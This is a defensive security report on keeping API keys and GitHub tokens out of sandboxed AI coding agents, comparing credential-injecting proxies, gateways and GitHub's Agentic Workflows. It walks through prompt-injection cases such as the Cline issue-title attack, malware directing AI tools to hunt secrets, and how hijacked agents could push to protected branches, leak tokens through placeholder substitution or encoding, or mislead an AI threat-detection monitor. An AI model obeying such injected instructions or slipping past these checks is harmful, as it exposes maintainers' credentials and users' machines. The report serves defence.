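OpenAI's certificate requirement makes a stolen token harder to use than an ordinary one, but easier to use than one bound to a certificate. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that an organisation can require every API request to present an accepted certificate along with the usual token, so a thief with only the token could not use it. But according to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, OpenAI doesn't tie the token to one certificate, even when the program used a certificate to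 obtain it. A thief with another certificate that meets the organisation's policy could therefore use the stolen token.

Google Cloud ties the whole login process to the program's certificate, according to its *Configure certificate-based access for Workload Identity Federation*. A GitHub job that logs in with an OIDC identity token does not get that protection, and an ordinary Gemini API key has no binding either.

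Binding a token to a private key fails if the key is also in the sandbox. The harness needs the key to sign its requests, and an attacker who can read the token from the harness's memory or files can usually read the key too. With both, the attacker can use the token anywhere.

Some computers have a security chip that signs requests without revealing the key. An attacker can't copy the key, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it in place by having the chip sign requests. To prevent that too, a program outside the sandbox would have to hold the key and decide which requests to sign.

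### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have stolen tokens on a large scale, but they got in through an agent in only one of four well-known cases between August 2025 and November 2026.

That case was an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026. Cline's developers used a Claude agent to sort new GitHub issues, and any GitHub user could trigger it. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an issue title could lead the agent to run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with a build cache shared with Cline's release workflow, which held the tokens for publishing new versions. After Khan published the flaw, Cline tried to revoke the tokens but left an npm token active.

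On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Isolation failed because a job open to strangers shared a cache with a job that held publishing tokens. Cline now publishes through OIDC, so it no longer needs to store an npm token.

In August 2025, attackers published versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, that contained malware. They had stolen the tool's npm publishing token through a conventional flaw in a GitHub workflow. The malware copied credentials from developers' machines to public GitHub repositories. It also instructed any AI command-line tools it found to look for sensitive files.

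SecurityWeek reports Wiz's estimate that about half the victims had such a tool installed, and that the tools sent out data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. In one phase, they used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

Aoki is an infostealer that targets agents' credentials, though it doesn't use an agent itself. Coker reports that earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. By October 2026 it was also collecting configuration files from Claude and Codex, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and other coding tools. Symantec's findings describe what the malware can steal and don't show how many developers have lost keys to it.

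The largest of the four, wfx-loot, began on November 10, 2026 and also required no agent. The attacker used valid GitHub tokens to open harmless-looking pull requests, which confirmed where each token could write. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories probed this way. About one in six of these pull requests went to a repository that the account didn't own but could access as a collaborator or organisation member.

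The attacker then pushed a script of about 1,500 lines that ran in GitHub Actions and collected the repository's secrets, including cloud credentials and keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. At least 1,835 repositories ran it and lost credentials, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. That is about 3% of those probed, but the total could be higher because researchers cannot see private repositories. The attacker usually reversed the change and deleted the workflow run within a minute.

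Most of the activity used personal access tokens and similar credentials. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* traced 173 of the probes, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to the hosting company Fly.io's GitHub App so that it could act for its users. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and could not determine how the attacker obtained the tokens. The App had permission to write code, pull requests and Actions settings, which was enough for every step of the attack. Tokens of this type expire after eight hours by default, but an App can renew them with a refresh token that lasts six months.

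Replacing the stolen tokens did not necessarily end the attacker's access. In Amazon's cloud, the script created long-lived keys and changed a role to accept any Amazon cloud account. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, it added identity rules that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored secret. These rules use the same kind of federation that can replace a model API key, so they still work after the victim replaces every token. Victims must find and remove the rules separately in each affected cloud account.

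## Proxies that add the credential outside the sandbox

A credential-injecting proxy is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real token and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. This keeps the token out of a thief's reach, whereas shorter lifetimes and narrower permissions reduce what a thief can do with a stolen token. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, argues that an agent needs "the effect of the credential", meaning the ability to call a service, but usually doesn't need to possess the credential.

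A proxy also removes the model API key from the harness, where the file-reading tool read it in Microsoft's test of Claude Code. The harness can then run with a worthless placeholder, and no tool in the sandbox can read the real key.

### One model call, step by step

Docker, a company that makes container software, offers sandboxes for running coding agents on a developer's machine. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. The table shows one call from the review agent to its model through such a proxy.

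| Step | What happens | What a thief in the sandbox can find |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The harness puts a placeholder where the key normally goes and addresses the request to the model provider | The placeholder |
| Destination check | The proxy decrypts the request and checks that it may go to this provider and that a stored key matches | The proxy's public certificate, and which domains it permits |
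| Lookup | The proxy fetches the real key from a store on the host | Nothing |
| Header | The proxy overwrites the authentication header, the line of the request that carries the key | Nothing, because the harness's own copy still has the placeholder |
| Forwarding | The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider | Nothing |
| Response | The proxy passes the model's reply back to the harness | The reply, including any secret that the provider repeats in it |

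Docker's usual placeholder is "proxy-managed". An attacker who got the review agent to post its environment variables in a comment, as in Comment and Control, would receive that placeholder instead of the model API key.

The real key is only as safe as the store on the host. Docker uses the operating system's credential store if there is one. On a Linux machine without one, which includes many servers, it saves the key in a file, where any program with read access can take it. The proxy can also fetch the key from a password manager or a cloud secret store when it needs it. By default, it keeps the key for 55 minutes before fetching it again.

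Overwriting the header also helps against uploads made with an attacker's key, an attack Rehberger demonstrated. The proxy would replace that key with the maintainer's, so the file would go to the maintainer's account. But Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* lists two headers that can carry an Anthropic key, so a proxy that rewrites one and forwards the other unchanged could still let the attacker's key through.

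### What the sandbox holds instead of the key

The simplest arrangement puts no credential in the sandbox. The hosting companies Vercel and Cloudflare both offer this. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), a program in the sandbox sends a plain request to GitHub, and code outside the sandbox attaches the token. That code can use the sandbox's ID to look up a different token for each sandbox. An operator can replace a token in one place, and the next request uses the new one.

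Many tools won't start without a key, so most products supply a placeholder. Some proxies ignore the placeholder and write the real key into every matching request. Docker's proxy does this for the services that Docker supports directly, and LangChain, whose LangSmith platform runs sandboxes for agents, does the same for GitHub's command-line tool.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, instead searches the request for the placeholder and replaces it with the real credential. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the proxy does this in headers and web addresses, and in the request body if the operator enables it. Replacement in the body is risky for services that publish text. If an operator enabled it for GitHub, an attacker could have the agent write the placeholder into a comment, and the proxy would put the real token in the published comment. Docker's custom secrets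 avoid this because Docker's proxy replaces placeholders only in headers chosen by the user or listed in the default settings.

OpenShell makes two checks before it replaces a placeholder. The network policy must allow this program to contact this destination, and the credential's own list must include the destination's host, port and path. A mistake in the network policy alone therefore doesn't expose a token. In NVIDIA's example, the policy permits an upload site, but the proxy rejects the agent's request to send the GitHub token there. The proxy also rejects unrecognised or expired placeholders.

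Another option is to give the sandbox a session token that works only at the proxy, as Nous Research does for Hermes, its open-source agent. The sandbox holds a random token for each model provider, stored under the variable name that the provider's software expects, and a proxy called iron-proxy exchanges it for the real key. The provider would reject the random token, but anyone who has it and can reach the proxy can use it. On Linux, that includes other containers on the same default network, but not other machines. The operator can replace these tokens without changing the providers' keys.

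The operator can also change the base address, the web address where the harness sends its model calls. The harness then calls a gateway, a proxy that handles model calls and holds the key. Claude Code supports this through one setting. Because the harness addresses its requests to the gateway, the gateway can read them without TLS interception. But changing the base address affects only model calls, so requests to GitHub need another solution.

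According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, OpenShell's gateway at inference.local removes any credential the sandbox supplies, forwards only a short list of headers, and chooses the model itself. For Anthropic, it accepts only requests to generate a reply, so the agent couldn't upload a file through it under anyone's key. But code in the sandbox could still contact the provider directly if the network policy allowed it. In the example in Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, the sandbox's allowlist blocks direct access to the real service, and only a separate container beside the sandbox has the key.

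| Variant | What a thief can copy | Where the copy works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | Nothing | Nowhere | Some tools refuse to start |
| Placeholder | A worthless string | Only in requests through the proxy | Replacing it in the wrong part of a request can publish the token |
| Session token | A token for the proxy | Anywhere that can reach the proxy | The operator has to issue and replace the tokens |
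| Changed base address | The gateway's address, and a session token if it requires one | Anywhere that can reach the gateway | It covers only model calls |

The review agent's maintainer can combine these approaches. A gateway suits the model API key because the agent needs to make only one kind of request to the provider. For GitHub, a proxy that adds the token to a header only on requests to GitHub's API would let the agent post reviews.

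### How Inspect keeps model keys out of its sandboxes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. Inspect users often run a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code inside a sandbox, sometimes with a model that may try to get around the test. AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes how such an agent can call a model without having an API key.

The operator changes the agent's base URL to a port inside the sandbox. A small proxy there passes each call to Inspect on the host, and Inspect makes the real call with its own key. The agent's credential headers never leave the sandbox, and Inspect drops nearly all of the agent's other headers unless the operator has approved them. The agent can't switch to an expensive model, because Inspect sends any request with an unrecognised model name to the model under test.

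Inspect also blocks tools that run on the model provider's computers, such as web search and code execution, unless the operator allows them. Without this rule, an agent in a sandbox with no internet access could still reach the web by having the provider fetch a page. Inspect requires images and documents to be included in the request, because a link would make a computer outside the sandbox fetch them. Anthropic's Cowork proxy blocks certain headers for the same reason.

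UK AISI acknowledges three remaining risks. By default, any process in the sandbox can call the model through the bridge, so a stranger's test script could run up the bill without having the key. An agent that gains administrator rights in its container can alter the replies that the agent program receives. Code in the sandbox can also read any credential that the operator puts there separately. Inspect has a second bridge for agents that run in its own process, but AISI warns against using it with adversarial models because the agent would have access to the host's files and network.

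METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts another gateway behind Inspect. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, evaluations on its cluster send their model calls to this gateway with credentials limited to the job. The gateway checks which models the job may use and passes the call to the right provider. An attacker who broke out of the sandbox and into the evaluation job would find the job's limited credentials, which are much less useful than the keys to several providers' accounts.

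### Secrets that come back in the response

A service can include the credential in its reply, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. The credential would then enter the sandbox even though the proxy added it outside.

Docker's proxy searches responses for the secret and masks it. It detects the secret in its original form and in three common encodings, but it can miss the secret if the service has changed it in another way, such as by splitting it between two fields. The proxy returns an error in place of a partial response or one it can't decompress, because it couldn't search either properly. Masking may make a legitimate response unreadable to the program that requested it.

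The masking applies only to custom secrets. If the review agent used Docker's built-in support for Anthropic and GitHub, the proxy wouldn't search the responses it passed back to the agent for credentials. NVIDIA's proxy doesn't rewrite responses at all. LangChain advises users not to put secrets in the identifying headers that its proxy adds, because the destination can send those headers back.

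Masking is therefore a weak defence, for the same reason that filtering the agent's output is. It is more reliable to attach the token only to requests to services that don't need to return it. Debugging services are especially risky, because some of them are designed to return whatever they receive.

### Redirects and wildcard domains

A redirect is a reply that tells a program to try another address. If the program in the sandbox follows it, the new request goes through the proxy, which can check the new domain before adding the real token. If the proxy itself followed the redirect, it could send the token to a site the maintainer never approved.

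Docker deals with a similar problem in container registries, which store the images that containers start from. A registry can tell a client to log in at a different server, so a malicious registry could direct the client to an attacker's server. Docker's proxy sends the registry password only to the registry's own host, a known partner, or an address the user has approved. An approved address must use HTTPS, and the login address must match it exactly, including the path.

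When LangChain's proxy fetches a credential from a customer's own server, the proxy rejects the agent's request if the server returns a redirect, an error or a malformed answer.

Wildcards match different subdomains in different products. In Docker, a single asterisk before example.com covers api.example.com but nothing deeper, and a double asterisk covers every level. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* uses the single asterisk for subdomains at any depth. A rule copied from Docker to Vercel could therefore send a token to more servers than its author intended. This matters most on domains where customers can create their own subdomains, because an attacker could create one too.

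A wildcard can also cover too little. Vercel's example attaches a GitHub token to all subdomains of github.com. Under Vercel's rules, the wildcard doesn't match github.com itself, which Git uses for fetching and pushing, so those requests would go out without the token. Docker's built-in GitHub service avoids the ambiguity by listing six exact domains.

### Plain HTTP, WebSockets and signed requests

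Anyone on the network path could read a token that the proxy added to an unencrypted HTTP request. Neither Docker nor E2B, another sandbox provider, injects credentials into these requests. Docker's proxy still forwards them if the network policy allows it, without removing credentials that the sandbox supplied, so an attacker's own key would pass through.

Vercel can't filter plain HTTP by domain, so an operator who needs plain HTTP must allow a range of IP addresses. Any traffic to that range then bypasses the domain rules and the credential injection. The review agent doesn't need plain HTTP, so its maintainer should block it.

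A WebSocket is a connection that begins as a web request and then stays open for messages in both directions. A proxy can add a token to the opening request, but some services expect it in a later message. If the operator enables it, NVIDIA's proxy can replace placeholders in text messages but not in binary ones. Docker's masking doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, so it would miss a secret that came back in one.

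Some services receive a signature made with the secret rather than the secret itself. A program that calls Amazon's cloud, for example, uses its secret key to sign the contents of each request. If the program signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and swapping text in a header won't correct it. The proxy has to discard the signature and make a new one with the real key, as NVIDIA's and LangChain's proxies can.

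Nous Research's proxy can't do this. If the operator has Amazon or Google Cloud credentials in the environment, the sandbox holds the real credentials, and the setup program only warns about it. The review agent would be affected if its maintainer bought access to Claude through Amazon.

### SSH keys and OAuth sign-in

Developers often keep the private keys that Git uses over SSH in an SSH agent, a helper program unrelated to AI agents. It signs login requests for other programs without giving them the keys. Docker can connect the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, so code in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the keys.

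A hijacked agent can still misuse the key without copying it, as it could with a key in a security chip. It could log in to GitHub as the developer and access every repository the developer can use. Docker turns on the connection to the key by default, although agents packaged in its newest format must request it. The review agent doesn't need this connection. LangChain's proxy passes SSH traffic through unchanged, so a program that logs in over SSH would need its own key in the sandbox.

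OAuth sign-in is difficult for these proxies because the token arrives in a response. After the user logs in on the provider's site, the provider sends a new token to the program that requested it. If that program runs in the sandbox, the token normally ends up there too.

Docker's proxy keeps the real token on the host and gives the agent a placeholder. It refuses to carry out the first login or any later token renewal over plain HTTP. A configuration author can turn off the placeholder substitution with a "passthrough" setting, which sends the provider's real response into the sandbox. A maintainer who uses someone else's configuration should check for this setting.

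### Corvic's test of its own product

Most of these sources are vendors' descriptions of what their products should do. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one such product, Corvic AI's Security Vault, from inside the sandbox. They work for Corvic AI and used their own account for the test.

In this system, the agent's code names a connector, a stored record of a service's address and how to log in to it. The vault adds the credential to requests to that address. On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They stated the expected result of every probe in advance.

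The positive control, a GitHub request that required a login, succeeded even though the code in the sandbox had supplied no credential. The negative controls were requests to OpenAI's API and to services that echo whatever they receive. The echoed requests contained no token, and OpenAI's API returned an error saying that authentication was missing. Both kinds of control are necessary because a sandbox with no working network would also leak nothing.

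The researchers also looked for the credentials where a thief would, including 20 environment variables, the file that holds the process's starting environment, and 12 common locations for login files. They tried the internal addresses that provide credentials to programs in Amazon's and Google's clouds, but got no answer. All 16 probes had the expected security result.

However, FRED rejected the connector's request because the vault was set to put the key in a header, and FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure that disclosed nothing.

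It also weakens half of the experiment. FRED never accepted a credential, so there is no sign that the vault was sending one correctly, and the credential's absence elsewhere is weaker evidence that the vault keeps it to its own service. The GitHub experiment, which used two of the repeating services and OpenAI's API, provides better evidence of this.

The study is a useful check that the basic mechanism works, but it didn't test the mechanism very hard. The researchers ran a fixed set of probes without repeating them. They did not test redirects, the capture of renewed OAuth tokens, or an attacker who controls the approved service. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets or separates customers. They suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the system.

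### What a proxy costs

Anthropic lists storing credentials in one place as an advantage because the operator has fewer copies to protect, but this also makes the proxy an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues cite an incident at Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised affected customers to replace their secrets.

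The operator must also protect the private key that the proxy uses for TLS interception, which Nous Research calls the most sensitive file in its setup. An attacker who had this key and could redirect the sandbox's traffic could pose as the proxy. According to Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Cloudflare and Vercel limit the damage by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, and Vercel discards it when the sandbox stops.

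The program that fetches the credential is another weak point. Docker's proxy can run a command on the host to obtain a token, and Docker tells users to keep that command's files outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise a hijacked agent could edit the files, and the proxy would run the agent's code on the host the next time it needed the token.

The proxy probably adds little delay. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls the delay "extremely minimal" because the proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, but gives no measurements. Time limits are more likely to cause problems. NVIDIA's gateway allows 60 seconds for a model call by default, and a model that reasons at length about a large pull request could exceed that. The operator can raise the limit.

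Certificates take more work, because some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates or accept only a particular one. Anthropic points out that some programs also ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy, as does the standard web-request function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Nous Research acknowledges that a Node.js program could bypass its proxy by opening its own connection. Such a program wouldn't obtain the real key, but it could send other data past the egress filter. Tuttle describes a firewall on the host that redirects all the sandbox's outgoing connections, including those from programs that ignore the proxy settings.

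Wrong configuration may be the most serious cost, because some mistakes remove a protection without any visible failure:

- In Vercel's firewall, a rule that adds a token only to certain paths doesn't block the others. Requests to the other paths still reach the service, without the maintainer's token but with any key the attacker supplied. The maintainer has to add a final rule that rejects them.
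- An update to LangChain's proxy settings replaces all of them. A program that renews the GitHub token before each run, and sends only the new token, would delete the list of allowed domains. Unless the organisation has a separate restriction, the sandbox could then reach any public site.
- Nous Research's software normally refuses to start a sandbox if the proxy isn't running. With one setting changed, it starts the sandbox with the real keys inside.

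Other mistakes are safer because the agent stops working, as with the FRED connector. For example, if an unattended job runs an agent from an outside configuration and nobody has already approved its use of a credential, Docker prints a warning and starts the agent without that credential. The agent's calls then fail.

The maintainer can catch many of these errors with the kinds of control that Kenney and colleagues used, by sending three test requests from inside the sandbox. The first should succeed with the token. The second goes to a service that repeats what it receives, and the reply should not contain the token. For the review agent, this request needs a temporary exception in the egress filter. The third tries to reach the model provider with a different key, and the proxy should either reject the request or replace the key. The maintainer should repeat all three tests after every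 change to the proxy's settings.

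## Doing the Git and GitHub work outside the sandbox

A proxy that only adds a token to a header adds it to any request that matches its rules, whether the agent is posting a review or closing every open pull request. A service that carries out the operation itself, with a token the agent never holds, can be more selective, because it can first check which branch a push would change or how many comments the agent is trying to post. Anthropic has built two systems of this kind and GitHub has built one, and they differ greatly in how much they check.

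### A push from Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs Anthropic's coding agent, including its harness, in a virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the Git program in the virtual machine originally held a limited credential that worked only at Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checked this credential and the contents of each push, including its branch, and then attached the real GitHub token.

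Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug on a branch called fix-login, and a hidden instruction in a file tells the agent to push to main, the project's default branch. The table shows how the original proxy handles a push to each branch.

| Step | Push to fix-login | Push to main |
|---|---|---|
| Git contacts the proxy | Sends the commits and the limited credential | Sends the commits and the limited credential |
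| Proxy checks the credential | Valid | Valid |
| Proxy checks the branch | Matches the session's branch | Doesn't match, so the proxy refuses the push |
| Proxy attaches the real token | Yes | No |
| GitHub | Updates the branch | Receives nothing |

A proxy that only added a header would have let both pushes through, because both go to the same web address. A narrower GitHub token wouldn't have helped either, since permission to write to a repository's contents covers every branch without separate protection.

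In Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, an earlier version of the documentation, the proxy limited pushes to the session's current working branch. In the current version, Anthropic's *cloud environments*, the proxy no longer limits which branch a push may change, so the push to main now reaches GitHub with the real token attached. The proxy does block branch deletions and tag pushes, and blocking tags is still useful because many projects publish a release when someone pushes one.

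GitHub then applies the repository's branch protection rules to the account the user connected. Anthropic warns that a rule doesn't block a session's push if the connected account can bypass it. Project owners often have bypass rights, so an owner who connects their own account may let a hijacked agent push to main, which the original proxy would have blocked. The owner can prevent this by removing the bypass or connecting an account without it.

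The proxy still blocks GitHub API requests and source archive downloads for any repository the user hasn't attached to the session, even if the repository is public. It also blocks every request to GitHub's GraphQL interface, where a program sends a query describing the data to return. A likely reason is that all GraphQL queries go to one address and name the repository inside the query, so the proxy would have to interpret each query to determine what it affects.

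Blocking GraphQL stops the pull-request and issue commands in GitHub's command-line tool from working, so the agent has to make those requests through GitHub's REST interface. It also can't use features that exist only in GraphQL, such as GitHub's current project boards. Organisations that run Claude Code sessions on their own machines have to provide Git credentials themselves, although they can choose to use Anthropic's proxy.

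### Why the harness left the container

Managed Agents, which Anthropic released as a public beta in April 2026, runs agents for customers' software. In its early version, the harness, the session's records and the code Claude wrote shared one container. That exposed the service's tokens to a hijacked agent, but Anthropic also had practical reasons for separating the three. If a container failed, the customer lost the session. Engineers could also hardly investigate a stuck session, because that meant opening a shell in a container that often held the customer's data.

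The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a tool name and an input and getting text back. If the container crashes, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can request a new container. The session's log is stored separately and survives a crash of either the harness or the container.

The change also made the service faster, because the harness starts a container only when the agent needs one. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

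This arrangement would have stopped the attack through the file reader in Microsoft's test of Claude Code. According to *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be Anthropic's own (a copy is on a public package mirror), the file tools and the shell both run in the session's container. The harness calls Claude from outside the container, so the container doesn't need a model API key, and a file reader that opened its own process's environment would not find one.

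### How an MCP call gets its token

Managed Agents can connect to GitHub, Slack and other services through MCP servers. The tokens for these connections stay in a vault, a credential store outside the sandbox:

1. The customer saves a token in the vault with the address of the MCP server that it is for.
2. The customer names the vault when starting a session.
3. Claude calls one of the server's tools, and the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session.
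4. The proxy finds the credential that matches the server's address and uses it to call the server.
5. The proxy returns the result, and neither Claude nor the harness receives the credential.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that Anthropic can renew expired OAuth tokens and that its API never returns a stored secret. Customers can replace or delete a credential without restarting a running session.

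The vault hides a token's value but does little to limit who can use it. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* quotes a warning in Anthropic's console that anyone with API key access to the workspace can use a stored credential in a session. An employee could start a session with a colleague's vault and act with the colleague's permissions. A thief with a stolen API key for that workspace could also misuse the GitHub credential in a vault without reading it. Giving the review agent its own workspace would limit this damage.

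*New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic later extended vaults to command-line tools, using placeholders that a proxy replaces with the real credentials. By default, the proxy replaces them in request bodies as well as headers, so a GitHub token stored this way could end up in a public comment, as it could with body replacement in NVIDIA's OpenShell. The maintainer can prevent this by restricting replacement to headers.

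### Can the agent read the Git token?

Anthropic handles Git differently from MCP. According to Anthropic, the service uses a repository's token to clone the code when the sandbox starts, then "wire[s]" the token into the local Git remote, which is a saved address for fetching and pushing code. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

An agent may be able to read a token that it doesn't need to handle. The simplest way to give a Git remote a token is to include the token in the remote's address, but Git saves that address as plain text in the repository's configuration file, which the agent's file reader could open. With older versions of GitHub's checkout step, the agent could also read a token from that file. The remote can instead point to a proxy that adds the token later, as Claude Code on the web does.

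In its post, Anthropic doesn't say which method the service uses. Its general claim that sandboxed code can never reach the tokens is consistent only with the proxy. Anthropic also doesn't say what permissions the token should have or whether anything checks which branch a push goes to.

hi120ki interprets the post as meaning that the service embeds the token in the remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to reach any credentials. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the review reports no test that would settle the matter. Another part of the developer reference, *Managed Agents*, is more specific. It places the token outside the container and describes a Git proxy, run by Anthropic, that adds the token after a request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's official page on the feature, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, doesn't specify where the token is stored.

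The token is therefore probably unreadable, but this conclusion is based on a description rather than a test. A customer could check by starting a session with a temporary token and searching the Git configuration, environment variables and login files for it.

Anthropic lists "repo" as the permission needed to clone private code or open pull requests. "Repo" is a scope of classic personal access tokens, and the theft of a classic token with that scope would expose far more than the theft of a fine-grained token for one repository. With either kind, the customer should protect important branches on GitHub, since Anthropic's documentation for this service describes no branch check.

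The review agent could avoid the problem because Managed Agents can clone a public repository without a token. The agent could read the code and commit to its own copy, but not push. It would post reviews through GitHub's MCP server, using a credential in the vault, and the maintainer could turn off that server's other tools.

The maintainer should still attach the project's own repository instead of the stranger's fork. Managed Agents automatically loads skills from a specific folder in an attached repository, so a fork could supply instructions to the agent, much as a stranger's configuration file can on a runner.

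### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions and has been in public preview since June 11 (GitHub, 2026). A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file, which a compiler turns into an Actions workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes the security design, which assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

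Programs in a GitHub Actions job normally share one machine and can often read each other's secrets. Agentic Workflows puts the agent in its own container and gives three other components the work that needs more access:

- The firewall carries the agent's web traffic and permits only listed domains.
- The model-call proxy holds the model API key and forwards the agent's calls to the provider.
- The MCP gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their tokens. The agent can read from GitHub through one of these servers but can't write through it.

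These components all run on the same virtual machine, so a flaw in the container software or the operating system could expose the tokens they hold. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also warns against relying on the model-call proxy to authenticate code that is already running in the agent's container. So if the job runs a stranger's tests, those tests might be able to run up the model bill without the key, as they could with Inspect's bridge.

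The agent's job has no access to the token that can write to GitHub. The agent can only request changes, and GitHub calls these requests safe outputs. The workflow saves them in a file, and a later job with write permission carries out or rejects them.

### One review comment, stage by stage

By default, the review agent wouldn't see a stranger's pull request through GitHub's MCP server. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes a March 17 release that introduced an "approved" trust threshold for public repositories, which hides content written by anyone other than owners, members and collaborators. The maintainer can lower the threshold, or add an approval label to individual pull requests after looking at them.

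Suppose the maintainer has lowered it and allows the agent one comment per run. The review then goes through six stages:

1. **Preparation.** A job checks whether the event may start the agent and cleans the pull request's text. It turns HTML tags, including hidden comments, into ordinary text and removes links to untrusted domains. An injected instruction in plain words survives this cleaning.
2. **Request.** The agent reads the change, writes its review and calls a tool named add_comment. The server behind this tool checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
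3. **Redaction.** After the agent exits, the job searches its output files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets and masks all but the first three characters of each. It then uploads the files for the next jobs.
4. **Threat detection.** Another AI agent, which can't write to GitHub, examines the review for leaked secrets and other suspicious content. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops.
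5. **Validation.** A job that has permission to post comments checks the request's fields, counts the requests and cleans the text. It also confirms that the target repository is permitted. If the maintainer has listed permitted domains for links, it removes links to any others.
6. **Posting.** The same job posts the comment, normally with a footer that links to the workflow run.

The validation order comes from GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1. Under the same draft, if a hijacked agent asks for five comments when the limit is one, the job must refuse all five instead of posting the first. This stops an attacker from flooding the pull request, but it also lets anyone who hijacks the agent suppress a genuine review by adding extra requests.

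By default, the job takes the pull request's number from the event that started the workflow, so a stranger couldn't redirect the comment to somebody else's pull request. Google's example workflow for labelling issues was flawed because it allowed this kind of redirection. The agent can choose the number only if the maintainer allows it.

These stages would also have made Comment and Control much less useful to a thief. In that attack, agents published the tokens in their environments, but here the model API key and the write token are outside the agent's container. GitHub lets the agent hold a read-only token. If this is the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, it expires when the agent's job ends, before a later job can post the comment. An agent could still get the token past redaction by encoding it, but the token would no longer work by the time the thief received it. A longer-lived token that the maintainer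 had left readable would still be useful to the thief.

The threat-detection agent is less dependable than the fixed checks. It normally uses the same AI engine as the agent it examines, and it reads text that a stranger may have influenced, so the same prompt injection could mislead both agents. The fixed checks aren't vulnerable to prompt injection, but they can't detect a well-written review that calls a dangerous change harmless.

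### What has changed since March

The March post describes only fixed checks on an agent's requests. By June, GitHub also listed the threat-detection job and the filter that limits whose content an agent may read. The October specification adds rules for when a trusted program uses files the agent wrote.

After an agent proposes a code change, a program with a GitHub token runs Git in a folder that the agent was able to edit. A hijacked agent could plant another folder there, with a Git configuration that points to a different repository or makes Git run a program. GitHub calls this checkout spoofing.

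To prevent this, the trusted program first consults a list of folders that the compiler produced before the agent ran. If it has to search for a folder, it stays within the job's workspace and uses only a Git command that doesn't run programs named in the Git configuration. It must also check the target repository against the permitted list before it pushes. GitHub acknowledges that a spoofed configuration could still make a permitted push take its content from another folder in the workspace. The review agent avoids this risk if the maintainer lets it post comments but not propose code.

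The workflow also keeps a separate copy of the notes an agent saves for later runs at each level of trust, because a run that reads strangers' text must not write to notes that a more trusted run will use. Cline lacked a similar separation, since the job that strangers could start shared a build cache with the job that published releases. GitHub's rule doesn't cover build caches, so maintainers still have to separate those themselves.

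The specification also lets a maintainer give each kind of write its own GitHub App token. A job could then post comments with a token that has no permission to start other workflows. These draft requirements are better evidence of what GitHub intends than of how well the system withstands an attack.

### Removing secrets without removing the build tools

GitHub wanted its agents to have no access to secrets, but acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters and scripts, which earlier steps have usually installed on the runner. An empty container would keep secrets out but leave the agent unable to build or test the code. Reinstalling everything inside the container would mean the firewall had to permit more download sites.

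In March, as a compromise, GitHub gave the container a read-only view of the runner's whole file system, with empty folders covering selected paths. The agent could use the installed tools but couldn't see what was in the covered folders. This protects only the covered paths, so the agent could read a key that an earlier step in the workflow had saved somewhere else. Anthropic's fix for Claude Code's file reader has a similar weakness, because it blocks only the sensitive files on a list.

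GitHub now describes a narrower arrangement for agents that need the runner's tools. The container receives only some of the system folders and environment variables, but it can read and write the runner's temporary folder and home directory, where login files are often kept. The maintainer should therefore avoid logging in to other services before the agent starts, or delete the resulting login files first.

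### Comparing the three designs

| Design | What stays inside the sandbox | What the outside service checks | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
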